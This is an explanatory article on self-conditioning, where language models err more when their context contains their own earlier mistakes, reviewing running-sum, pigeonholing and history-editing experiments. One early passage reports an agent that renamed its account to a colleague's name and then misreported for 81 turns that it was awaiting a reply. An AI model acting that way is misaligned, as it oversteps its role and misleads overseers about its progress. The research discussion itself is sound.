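# Self-conditioning of language models on their own earlier mistakes

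## Background: how a model's earlier answers become its input

Self-conditioning is the tendency of a language model to make more mistakes when its input already contains its own earlier mistakes. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which are programs in which a model works through a long task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and acting on the results. In both settings, the model reads its earlier answers before it writes the next one. Several experiments suggest that wrong answers among them make further wrong answers more likely. Researchers disagree about how large and how general the effect is, what causes it, and whether newer models that reason at length before answering still show it. The question matters most for long tasks and for repeated games, where one odd move stays in the model's input in every later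 round.

### How the text accumulates

A language model generates text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then generates the next token from this longer text (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*, lecture slides). This process is called autoregressive generation. The text grows while the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine the probabilities, stay fixed. The process has no step that deletes a bad token.

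A conversation works the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that chat models, like all models of this type, continue a sequence of tokens. Chat software joins the messages into one long text, with markers that show who wrote each part, and the model continues it. OpenAI's guide for developers calls each request to a model "independent and stateless". The model itself carries nothing over from one request to the next, so its earlier replies have to be sent back to it as part of the new input.

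Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney", and the user then asks how many people live there. The model now reads the first question, its own answer and the second question. Markers identify "Sydney" as the model's answer, but nothing indicates that it is wrong. All the text a model reads before producing its next output is its context, and a message to the model together with its reply is a turn.

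The software determines how much of the earlier conversation a model sees. Generally, each reply "becomes part of the input for the next turn", according to *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models. Many models write out reasoning before they reply. Most of Anthropic's current models keep that reasoning in the context by default, but on older ones the system removes it from earlier turns. When a conversation grows very long, the software can also replace its older parts with a summary. According to the guide, accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, whatever the text contains. A model can therefore do worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even if it made no mistakes in between.

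Most of the messages an agent receives during a run are tool results, and the whole sequence of turns or actions is called a trajectory. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a trajectory from a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The log alone does not show why. The agent may have reasoned sensibly on each turn from the false belief that it had asked the right person, or the repeated "still waiting" reports in its context may have made another one the most likely continuation.

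### A running sum that goes wrong

A simple addition task can separate these possibilities. A model receives a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the user names one word, and the model must add that word's number to the running total and reply with the new total. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiments on a task of this kind because a single step is so easy that all but the smallest models tested got the first one right almost every time. The table shows six turns of an invented run.

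| Turn | Word and number | Correct total | One slip, then correct additions | One slip, then further slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, +12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | river, −5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | chair, +30 | 37 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | stone, +8 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| 5 | cloud, +21 | 66 | 56 | 47 |
| 6 | bread, −14 | 52 | 42 | 33 |

Suppose first that the model has a 1% chance of getting the addition wrong at each turn, regardless of its earlier answers. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 6% over six turns and 63% over a hundred, even though the model is no less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1.

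Now suppose the slip happens at turn 3, where the model writes 27 instead of 37. In the fourth column it correctly adds 8 to 27 to get 35, and it goes on adding correctly to the end. Every total from turn 3 onward is ten too low, though the model has made only one mistake. This is error propagation, and it would happen in the same way to a person who keyed one wrong figure into a calculator.

Self-conditioning would make the model more likely to add incorrectly once the mistaken 27 is in its context. In the last column, the model gets 27 + 8 wrong and slips again at turn 5. That run alone can't establish self-conditioning, because three slips in six turns can happen by chance. The evidence has to come from many runs, in which new slips are more frequent after earlier slips than they would be without them.

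Whether the difference between the two runs shows up depends on how the experimenter marks the replies. Marking each reply against the correct total gives four wrong answers out of six in both runs. Under turn accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues define it, a reply is right if the model correctly updated the total it held, even if that total was already wrong. By that standard, the fourth column contains one mistake and the last column three. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given step.

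*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured effect of a mistake depends on how the later steps are marked. The researchers gave small and mid-sized open models chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool transformed a number by a hidden formula, and whether the result was odd or even determined which tool the model should call next. When the researchers marked steps against the one correct chain, the models got 0 of 869 steps right after leaving it. They could not have scored higher however well they worked, because the correct numbers depended on the hidden formulas. When the researchers instead marked each step from the value the model actually had, accuracy after a mistake was lower than in a clean context by a relative 15% for one model and 32% for another.

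Only that remainder could be self-conditioning, and it is much smaller than the total loss. It is also uncertain, with 89% intervals of 2% to 27% and 7% to 50%. The model with the larger drop was following the odd-or-even rule backwards, so it was hardly doing the task. The other models made too few mistakes to measure. Noorain and colleagues offer the result as a hypothesis that two small models support.

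### The constant-error baseline

To find out whether mistakes breed mistakes, one needs to know what a long run would look like if they did not. Let p be the chance that the model gets any one step right, the same at every step and independent of what came before. The chance of getting t steps right in a row is then p multiplied by itself t times:

success over t steps = p^t

The length that the model completes without error half the time is the t for which p^t equals one half. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), and so

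t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 this comes to 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 to about 693. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the achievable length about ten times greater, so small gains in accuracy per step matter a lot on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues give the formula for any success rate, not only one half. They state that it assumes every step has the same accuracy, independent of earlier steps, and that the model never repairs an error.

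Real agents sometimes come close to this pattern. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, in human working time. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of task fitted the results roughly as well as METR's more complicated curve. An agent with a constant failure rate has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord calls the fit only suggestive. He also points out that pooling easy and hard tasks makes success fall more slowly with task length than a constant rate would predict. A failure rate that rises within each run would make success fall faster, and the two effects could cancel. A good fit to pooled results is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate within a single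 run is constant.

Studies have found both stable and rising error rates per step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs under fixed rules, and found that the error rate per step barely changed as the number of disks grew. However, the researchers could estimate that rate by sampling steps at random and giving the model the correct position each time, which leaves no earlier mistakes for self-conditioning to act on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) followed agents through long runs of their own and found that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Self-conditioning could explain this drop, but so could error propagation, the length of the context or steps that get harder towards the end.

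### What changes when errors come in clusters

Wang and colleagues call p^t "only a baseline", because dependence between steps can push the true chance of success well above or below it. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect the dependence to be harmful because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". The simplest way to add this dependence is a two-state model, used here only as an illustration, with numbers that don't come from any experiment. The chance that the next step is wrong is a after a correct step and b after a wrong one. If b equals a, earlier steps don't matter and the model reduces to the constant-error baseline. If b is larger than a, mistakes cluster.

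Two quantities follow. Let e be the long-run share of steps that are wrong. A wrong step comes either after another wrong step, which accounts for e × b of all steps, or after a correct one, which accounts for (1 − e) × a. So e = e × b + (1 − e) × a, and solving for e gives

long-run share of wrong steps = a / (a + 1 − b)

A series of consecutive errors has a 1 − b chance of ending at each step, so its mean length is 1/(1 − b). In the next table, a stays at 0.01 and b varies. The first step of each run has the same 1% chance of error as any step after a correct one.

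| b | Long-run share of wrong steps | Mean length of a series of errors | Chance of 100 steps without error | Average number of wrong steps in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | about 1 | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2 | 37% | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10 | 37% | 8.4 |

The fourth column is the same in every row because each step in an error-free run follows a correct step. The chance of completing 100 steps without error is therefore 0.99^100, or 37%, regardless of b. The run length that each model completes without error half the time is likewise 69 steps. A benchmark that passes only flawless runs would give the three models the same score, even though the last one gets the next step wrong nine times in ten after a mistake.

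The cases differ only in what happens after the first mistake. Among runs of 100 steps that contain at least one error, the average number of errors is about 1.6 for b = 0.01, 3.1 for b = 0.5 and 13 for b = 0.9. Khanal and colleagues make a related criticism of pass-or-fail scores, which give zero both to an agent that finishes eight of ten subtasks and to one that finishes only one. Accuracy at each step, averaged over all runs, also reflects the difference because it includes the steps after a mistake. With b = 0.9, it starts at 99%, drops to about 94% by step 10 and levels off near 91%.

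The marking problem from the running sum is more severe here. If an experimenter compares every reply with one fixed correct answer, and the model cannot return to that answer after its first mistake, every later step counts as wrong. The measured b is then 1 for any model, even one that still adds as reliably as before.

The two-state model depends only on the last step, so after one correct answer, earlier mistakes no longer have any effect. In a real context those mistakes stay in view, and their effect may depend on how many there are. The model also treats every error as repairable. Wang and colleagues sketch a variant with a third state, a failure from which the run cannot return. With a 3% chance of error at each clean step and a 5% chance that an uncorrected error turns fatal at the next, about one run in ten avoids fatal failure for 100 steps if the agent never recovers from errors.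 If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about six in ten do.

Even with careful marking, finding b well above a would not prove that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Suppose half of all runs are easy and never contain errors, while the other half are hard and have a constant error rate of 2%. The average rate across all steps is 1%. The rate after a mistake is 2%, double the average, but only because every mistake occurs in a hard run. Wang and colleagues raise the same doubt about most of the published evidence from agents, where task difficulty may explain part of the link between one error and the next. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting mistakes into the context, in numbers unrelated to the run's difficulty, and then measuring what the model does next.

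## The view that mistakes cause further mistakes

Sinha and colleagues (ICLR 2026) inserted mistakes into the context in this way, and their experiment is the main evidence that a model's errors cause more errors. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the contexts of ten models and found large drops in accuracy on code, geometry and multiple-choice questions. These two studies are the best evidence for the view, though they measure rather different things.

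### The running-sum task in full

The dictionary in the running-sum task pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99, and the model may reply only with the new total. The design leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. The dictionary is in the context, so the model doesn't have to remember any facts, and the user names the word, so the model doesn't have to plan. It only has to look up a number, read the last total and add the two. Sinha and colleagues drew new numbers for every run. They used a wide range of numbers so that a second mistake would rarely cancel the first by chance.

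Seven models with publicly available weights each did the task 100 times. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three were from Google's Gemma3 family, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

That figure alone doesn't show that mistakes cluster, because a model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would also have made at least one mistake in half its runs by turn 15. The evidence against a constant rate is that turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

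Randomness in choosing tokens did not fully explain the mistakes either. The trends were the same at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. For Gemma3 12B, the researchers also tried sampling several replies at each turn and keeping the most common one, which helped only slightly.

They then broke the task into its parts. Models that only had to look up a number, or only had to add two numbers, were nearly perfect over long runs. When the user supplied the number and the model had to add it to its last total, accuracy was much better than on the full task but still declined slowly. Only this version and the full task make the model use its own earlier replies, so the results would fit the view that those replies cause the decline. They would also fit the view that doing two or three things at once is harder than doing one.

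The difficulty of the step seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) directly compares the running sum with a written counter that goes up by one each turn, using Qwen3 models of the same sizes. The counter stays accurate where the sum fails, even though both tasks require the model to read back its own last reply. Reading it back therefore can't be enough to cause a decline, and the step probably has to be hard enough for a first mistake to happen.

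### Replacing the earlier answers

A model's accuracy per turn could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills with the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run the two happen together, so observing ordinary runs isn't enough to separate their effects.

Sinha and colleagues separated them by rewriting the model's past replies before sending the conversation back to it, without marking the change. They filled the history with totals in the usual format and made a chosen share of them wrong, from none to all. This share is the induced error rate. They then measured how often the model updated the total correctly at a fixed later turn, such as turn 100.

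Inducing errors at a set rate keeps hard runs from ending up with more mistakes than easy ones. The context is also about the same length, and the replies look the same, at every rate. So if accuracy at turn 100 falls as the induced error rate rises, the wrong answers are the cause.

Turn accuracy takes the last total as given, so it would count a reply as an error if the model noticed that the total was wrong and added up all the turns again, even though the instructions ask for the sum over all turns. This is unlikely to have happened often. When Qwen3-32B, Gemma3 27B and two much larger models had to answer at once, they failed to add the values of even two words in a single turn, so recomputing a sum of a hundred values was far beyond them.

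When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start because the context was longer. It fell further as the induced error rate rose. The researchers also tested three much larger models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the last of which has about a trillion parameters. With an error-free history, these models were nearly perfect at turn 100, so the longer context barely affected them. Their accuracy still dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, so the wrong answers must account for almost all of their loss.

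The size of the effect is harder to judge because Sinha and colleagues plot these results without giving the values in the text. Cost also limited them to 20 to 50 runs for each large model. With 20 runs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, compared with four for 100 runs. A steady decline in accuracy across many error rates is still convincing, but samples this small can't reliably show small differences between models.

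The paper describes the effect of model size on self-conditioning in two ways. In the text, the researchers write that increasing the size of the model is not sufficient to mitigate self-conditioning, but in the figure caption they write that it "increases self-conditioning". Both could be true, depending on what one measures. Suppose a small model's accuracy falls from 70% on a clean history to 40% on one containing mistakes, while a large model's falls from 99% to 50%. The large model loses 49 points and the small one 30, so by the size of the fall the large model conditions more strongly on its mistakes. It is also more accurate than the small model on either history. For someone choosing a model, accuracy is what matters, and a larger fall may only mean that the model started with higher accuracy.

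### From planted mistakes to ordinary runs

In the experiment the researchers choose how many earlier answers are wrong. In an ordinary run, the model's own replies determine it. A little algebra connects the two. Let r be the share of earlier answers that are wrong, and let f(r) be the chance that the next answer is wrong given that share. Rewriting the history measures f directly, one value of r at a time. In a long ordinary run, r drifts upward while f(r) is larger than r and downward while it is smaller, so it settles where

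r = f(r)

If f rises linearly from a on a history with no errors to b on a history of only errors, the long-run share of errors is the same as in the two-state model.

If a is 1% and b is 50%, that share is about 2%. Accuracy would fall from 99% to 50% with the rewritten histories, but in its own runs the model would make about two mistakes in a hundred instead of one.

The result is very different if the curve is steep at the start. Suppose the chance of error rises in a straight line from 1% to 30% as the share of earlier answers that are wrong goes from zero to a tenth, and stays at 30% or more after that. Then f(r) is larger than r everywhere below 30%, so the error rate in a long run can't settle below 30%. A few early mistakes would be enough to start the rise toward that level.

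So the left end of the curve, where only a few answers are wrong, matters most for a capable model in normal use. Histories in which half or all of the answers are wrong make the effect easy to see, but they rarely occur unless something has already gone badly. In ordinary runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models falls over successive turns, which suggests that the effect also occurs when fewer answers are wrong. But part of that fall comes from the growing context, and the researchers don't report how much.

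Every turn in their task repeats the same kind of step, and they leave to future work whether mistakes carry over between different kinds of action. They describe the effect as an observation about the models they tested, not a property of the architecture, so further training might change it. In their follow-up tests, the effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, and it shrank when the software dropped older turns from the context.

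### Looking for the effect in failed agent runs

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents doing more realistic work. They used a collection of failed agent runs that Zhu and colleagues had published with notes on what went wrong in each. The runs came from three benchmarks: GAIA, which poses questions that take research and tool use; ALFWorld, a text version of household chores; and WebShop, a simulated online store. Sinha and colleagues picked out the runs in which, according to the notes, the agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resemble self-conditioning.

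Some of the examples fit this view better than others. In one ALFWorld run, the agent wrote itself a summary that left out which objects it had visited and what it had found there, and its later summaries left out the same things. The first summary seems to have served as a template. In a WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This could also be self-conditioning, but an agent that didn't know a better way to search would do the same even if its earlier searches weren't in its context.

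The percentages are weak evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents repeat a mistake a few times and then recover. Nobody reran the tasks with the early mistakes removed, which would be necessary to show that they caused the later ones. Some of the categories the researchers counted also include plain error propagation. One covers agents that misjudge their progress because of their own earlier outputs, but an agent that wrongly believes it has finished half a job and then sensibly starts on the other half has made only one mistake.

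The researchers warn that whether a step in these tasks is correct is a matter of judgement, which is one reason they give for preferring the controlled experiment. The counts are best read as a sign that repeated mistakes are common among agents that fail.

### Asking the same question again

Nam and colleagues, at Stanford University and the University of Washington, started from a familiar problem in which a chatbot repeatedly gives a user the same broken bug fix, then gives a working one as soon as the user opens a new chat. They call this pigeonholing, meaning that a bad context limits the model to a narrow set of answers.

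In their basic design, the user asks a question and the researchers insert a wrong answer as the model's reply. The user then asks the same question again, without hinting that the answer was wrong. After a set number of repetitions, the researchers compare how often the model's next answer is right with how often it is right in a fresh conversation. In a parallel version, the user suggests the wrong answer instead. For questions with a limited list of options, the wrong answer is picked at random from the incorrect options. For open questions, it is usually the model's most common mistake.

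The first group of models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 43 questions about shapes and how they intersect, 50 times each. After two copies of a wrong answer, the models lost an average of 37% of their original accuracy, or about 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1 fell from 46% to 17%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 65% to 38%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 85% to 79%. With so few questions, Claude's fall amounts to about two questions' worth of answers. Claude lost more, 16 points, when the wrong answer came from the user.

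For code, the researchers used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. They ran each model once on 511 problems and kept 50 that it had failed. On those 50, success was 36% lower on average in attempts that followed five turns of wrong solutions than in fresh attempts.

This number doesn't carry over to coding in general, because the model had already failed every problem in the set once. A problem that it can never solve scores zero with or without the planted solutions, so the entire fall comes from problems that it solves on some tries and not on others. Problems that it nearly always solves, which for a strong model would be much of its everyday work, are mostly missing. The comparison between the two conditions is still fair, since both use the same problems. It shows that a wrong solution in the context can keep a model from benefiting from a second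 try, as happens to the user with the stubborn bug. Nam and colleagues also point out that the scores can't be compared between models, because each model had its own set of 50 problems.

The other seven models were small and open, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Three of them were tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering science, professional knowledge and social reasoning, with one, two, three or five copies of a wrong answer in the context. The table shows their average accuracy across the six benchmarks.

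| Copies of a wrong answer | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 65% |
| 1 | 24% | 48% | 59% |
| 2 | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 19% | 41% | 52% |
| 5 | 16% | 38% | 49% |

Accuracy fell with every extra copy, and the first copy accounted for two thirds of the total loss for Gemma-2, half for Qwen2.5 and two fifths for Qwen3. The results behind these averages again varied widely. With five copies in the context, Qwen3 4B lost only about two points each on ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. But its accuracy fell from 67% to 36% on questions about people's motives, and from 41% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

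### How much of the harm is copying

Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. After five copies of a wrong answer, Qwen3 4B scored 15% and Gemma-2 2B scored 3%. A model can only do that much worse than guessing if something draws it to a wrong option.

Nam and colleagues checked how often the models' wrong choices matched the planted answer. Three of the options are wrong, so about a third of the wrong choices would match by chance if the planted answer had no influence. With two copies in the context, the share that matched ranged from 45% to 87% across the seven small models, and with ten copies it ranged from 75% to 99%.

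The table combines these shares with accuracy figures for the same benchmark, GPQA Diamond, to split the answers of the three models that have both figures.

| Model | Right, nothing planted | Right, five copies | Chose the planted answer, five copies | Chose another wrong answer, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 14% | 3% | 91% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29% | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41% | 15% | 77% | 8% |

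If nothing is planted, about two thirds of a model's wrong answers should fall on the two wrong options that the researchers didn't pick. That is roughly 58% of all answers for Gemma-2, 47% for Qwen2.5 and 39% for Qwen3. After five copies of the planted answer, those two options received only 6%, 29% and 8%. The planted answer replaced both right answers and other wrong ones, and copying it accounts for the whole loss of accuracy.

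The researchers also measured how varied the answers were, using entropy. If a model picks option i with probability p_i, the entropy of its answers is

H = −Σ p_i × log2(p_i)

For four options, entropy is 0 when the model always picks the same one and 2 when it picks all four equally often. On 50 GPQA questions, with 50 answers to each, the seven models started with entropies between 0.58 and 1.30. After ten copies of a wrong answer, five models were at about 0.03 or less, so they gave practically the same answer every time. Meta's two Llama models kept more variety, at 0.15 and 0.48. Nam and colleagues describe the models as becoming more confident, but entropy here measures only how consistently a model repeats itself.

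They then planted correct answers instead, and entropy fell in much the same way. After ten copies of the right answer, the same five models had an entropy of 0.05 or less. The models therefore narrowed their answers towards whatever was in the context, right or wrong.

The same thing happened on tasks with many good answers. In one coding test, the researchers planted unusual but working solutions. One problem asks whether a string made of the letters a, b and c can become "abc" with at most one swap. A normal program counts the letters that are out of place, but the planted one listed all six possible strings with the answer to each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced such a list in 50 fresh attempts, but after seeing the list as its own earlier reply, it produced one all 50 times. The test had only five problems, and the models differed. Claude adopted the planted approach in most attempts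 on four of them, while GPT-4.1 did so on one.

Open-ended questions from real users gave a similar result. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 49 different replies in 50 tries at questions from PRISM, a dataset of conversations on value-laden subjects. The average fell to 8 after five turns showing one of the model's own replies. It fell from 42 to 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 48 to 46 for GPT-4.1.

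The models also copied opinions. The researchers asked them 56 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law should allow employers to monitor staff with tracking tools. In fresh conversations, the models gave the same answer to a question more than 95% of the time. They switched sides in 28% of answers when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when the user said they held it. An answer presented as the model's own can thus influence it more than one from the user, although on the geometry questions the two did about equal harm on average.

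### Where copying can't be the explanation

Nam and colleagues show that a wrong answer makes a model likely to repeat that answer when the question comes up again, but not that it makes the model worse at other questions. This still counts as self-conditioning under a broad definition, since an error in the model's context causes the later error. But the model is repeating one mistake, and its tendency to repeat earlier answers helps whenever the earlier answer was right.

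Copying earlier answers can't explain why accuracy on the running-sum task drops as the induced error rate rises. Each turn asks for a new total, which matches an earlier one only by coincidence, so a model that copied an old total would almost always be wrong, whether or not that total was correct. Copying should therefore reduce accuracy by about the same amount at every induced error rate. Something more general must carry over from the history, perhaps the pattern of replies that don't follow from the question. Sinha and colleagues compare it to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

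The two experiments correspond to different situations an agent can face. The pigeonholing results apply quite directly to an agent that retries a failed search, because it faces the same question again with its previous attempt in view. The WebShop agent that kept rewording its search seems to be an example. The running sum is closer to the situation of an agent that makes a mistake and moves on to the next step. That situation is more worrying on a long task, but the evidence for it covers only one kind of step, repeated a hundred times.

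In both studies the researchers wrote the mistakes into the context. Nam and colleagues also had three small models answer the same GPQA question three times in a row, reading their own previous attempts each time. Accuracy rose from 29% to 37% for Qwen2.5 3B, from 11% to 15% for Gemma-2 2B and from 43% to 54% for Qwen3 4B. The rise means little if a question counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, because accuracy then can't fall. This set-up also differs from the one with planted mistakes because some of the first answers are right and stay in the context.

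## The view that the harm is uneven and often has other causes

Someone can accept that mistakes an experimenter plants in the context do damage and still doubt that a model's own mistakes explain much of what goes wrong in ordinary long runs. Planted mistakes may not affect the model the way its own do. Long runs also get worse because the context grows, the questions get harder or the model loses track of the task. Most of a capable model's earlier replies are right, and it may need them.

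Most of the researchers who supply this evidence found that a model's earlier replies can do real harm, but that the harm depends heavily on the model, the task and even the wording of the instructions.

### Replacing every earlier reply with one word

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, started from finished conversations instead of writing their own. They used 627 tasks of six kinds: calling software functions, writing code, querying databases, solving maths problems, describing tables in words and summarising documents. Each task had one version in which the user gives the whole instruction at once and another in which a simulated user reveals it piece by piece over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B all scored lower on the piecemeal version, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

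To measure how much of that loss came from the models' own replies, the researchers replayed each piecemeal conversation with the same user messages, but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. This change, called neutralization, raised the average score across 2,973 runs from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). Splitting up the instruction had lowered scores by about 0.19 on average, so neutralization recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

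Neutralization also shortens the context, which might help by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On the 264 runs in this comparison, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the length-matched version by 0.068. A shorter context therefore doesn't explain the gain, although a long string of identical words is unusual in a conversation and may have its own effects.

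The averages combine very different results across tasks and models. Neutralization raised scores by 0.223 on function calls and lowered them by 0.133 on code. It lowered DeepSeek V3.2's scores by 0.149 and raised those of the other four models. Code scores may have fallen because a partly finished program is useful to the model that has to finish it.

On the four kinds of task that a model either passes or fails, the original runs contained 595 failures and 1,329 successes. Neutralization turned 303 of the failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of the successes (14.7%) into failures. Some failed runs would succeed on a second try with no change, so 50.9% is an overestimate of the benefit. If neutralization did nothing more than give the model another try, about as many runs would switch in each direction. The evidence of a benefit is that 108 more runs switched to success than to failure,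 or 5.6% of all runs.

The size of the excess also depends on how often the model originally fails. At these two switching rates, neutralization would have no net effect if about 22% of the original runs had failed, and it would do more harm than good below that. In these data, 31% failed.

### Why 63.7% is not a general rate

Li and colleagues then selected runs in which the model had passed with the full instruction but failed with the piecemeal one or, on tasks with graded scores, had lost at least 0.10. There were 977 such runs, about a third of the total, and the researchers took up to eight for each pairing of model and task, 237 in all. In each run, they replaced one earlier reply at a time with a neutral one and let the model write everything after it again. At least one edit improved the result in 151 of the 237 runs (63.7%).

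The runs were chosen before the effects of the edits were known, so they weren't selected for being easy to improve. But they had all failed, and a run that has failed a pass-or-fail task can't get worse, so every random change in its outcome counts as an improvement. Each run also had about six edits, and one success was enough for the run to count. If each edit had only a 10% chance of being followed by a pass, for whatever reason, about 47% of runs would have at least one success. On the pass-or-fail tasks the actual share was 48.4%.

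Chance plays some part. Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 runs and repeated it twice. In 17 runs, the three results didn't all fall into the same class (better, unchanged or worse), even though the software was set to pick the most likely token every time. They compared each edit with the original run rather than with fresh reruns of it, so it is hard to say how many failures would have been resolved without an edit.

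Chance can't fully explain these results, though. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a run helped. If each of a run's six edits had that chance of helping, about nine runs in ten would have had at least one helpful edit. The real share was lower because the helpful edits were concentrated in fewer runs. Of the 151 runs with a helpful edit, 100 had more than one. Some runs may have been so close to succeeding that many different changes were enough, while in others no single reply caused the failure.

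Of the edits to single replies, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse. If mistakes compounded, removing an early reply should help more than removing a late one. Li and colleagues found that earlier removals did help more, but the correlation between a reply's position and the benefit of removing it was weak (−0.139).

The 63.7% figure comes from badly degraded runs that each had several chances to improve. Even if that rate held for all 977 such runs, only about a fifth of all runs would contain a reply worth removing.

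### Real conversations

The piecemeal tasks are artificial because every message belongs to a single problem, whereas real users change the subject. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, from a small Qwen3 to GPT-5.2, write the next reply at each turn. The models saw either the full history or a reduced version, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

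For three of the four models, replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries or keeping only the last exchange led to answers about as good as those from the full history, or better. Removing all the model's replies but keeping the user's messages was riskier and matched the full history on quality for only one model. Deleting the user's earlier messages as well made answers much worse. A model's earlier replies often matter little because people often ask something new. GPT-5 classed 36.4% of the later messages as requests that a model could answer without seeing the earlier conversation.

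In this comparison, the earlier replies came from whichever chatbot the person had originally used. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did better with those replies than without them. When Huang and colleagues gave each tested model its own earlier replies instead, these two did better without them. For these two models at least, whether the history helped seems to have depended on which model wrote it, and the original chatbots were mostly stronger models.

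Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for cases where a model relies so heavily on its earlier replies that errors, inventions or habits of style carry over into later ones. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, and later with another called t-SNE. The model reused a setting from the first program in the second, where it caused a bug. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label GPT-5.2's replies, and it labeled 104 of 729 turns (14.3%) as polluted, spread over 39.3% of the conversations.

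Only some of these cases are self-conditioning on mistakes. In the largest category, with 39 cases, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. The earlier reply may have been good when the model wrote it. In another 27 cases, the model repeated a false claim, which fits the definition much better.

The researchers also tested whether the length of the earlier replies caused the pollution. In the 96 turns from the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the pollution disappeared every time. This is weaker evidence against length than it seems. The test covered only turns that already had the problem, and unrelated text contains no false fact or old program for the model to carry over, so the pollution was almost certain to disappear. The test also doesn't show whether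 the new answers were better.

Other tests with altered histories also had mixed results. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared models that generated their own history with models given one from GPT-5.5. In one kind of conversation, the GPT-5.5 replies helped, apparently by restating conditions that the user had mentioned only in passing, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed those replies. In another kind, where old information could mislead, most models did better with a history they hadn't written, whether or not it contained replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) explains that removing replies can backfire because users often ask a model to change a draft or explain a step that exists only in its earlier reply.

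### Harm without a mistake

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran a cleaner paired test using 48 school-level maths problems, each split into four to nine pieces. He gave each model the same user messages twice, once with the model's own earlier replies included and once without them.

| Model | Solved with own replies | Solved without them | Difference (95% interval) |
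|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 0.208 (0.063 to 0.354) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 0.104 (0.000 to 0.208) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 0.292 (0.146 to 0.438) |

Keeping the replies did harm on short tasks. Across the three models, 34 cases succeeded only without the replies and 5 only with them. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B but not for Llama-4 Scout.

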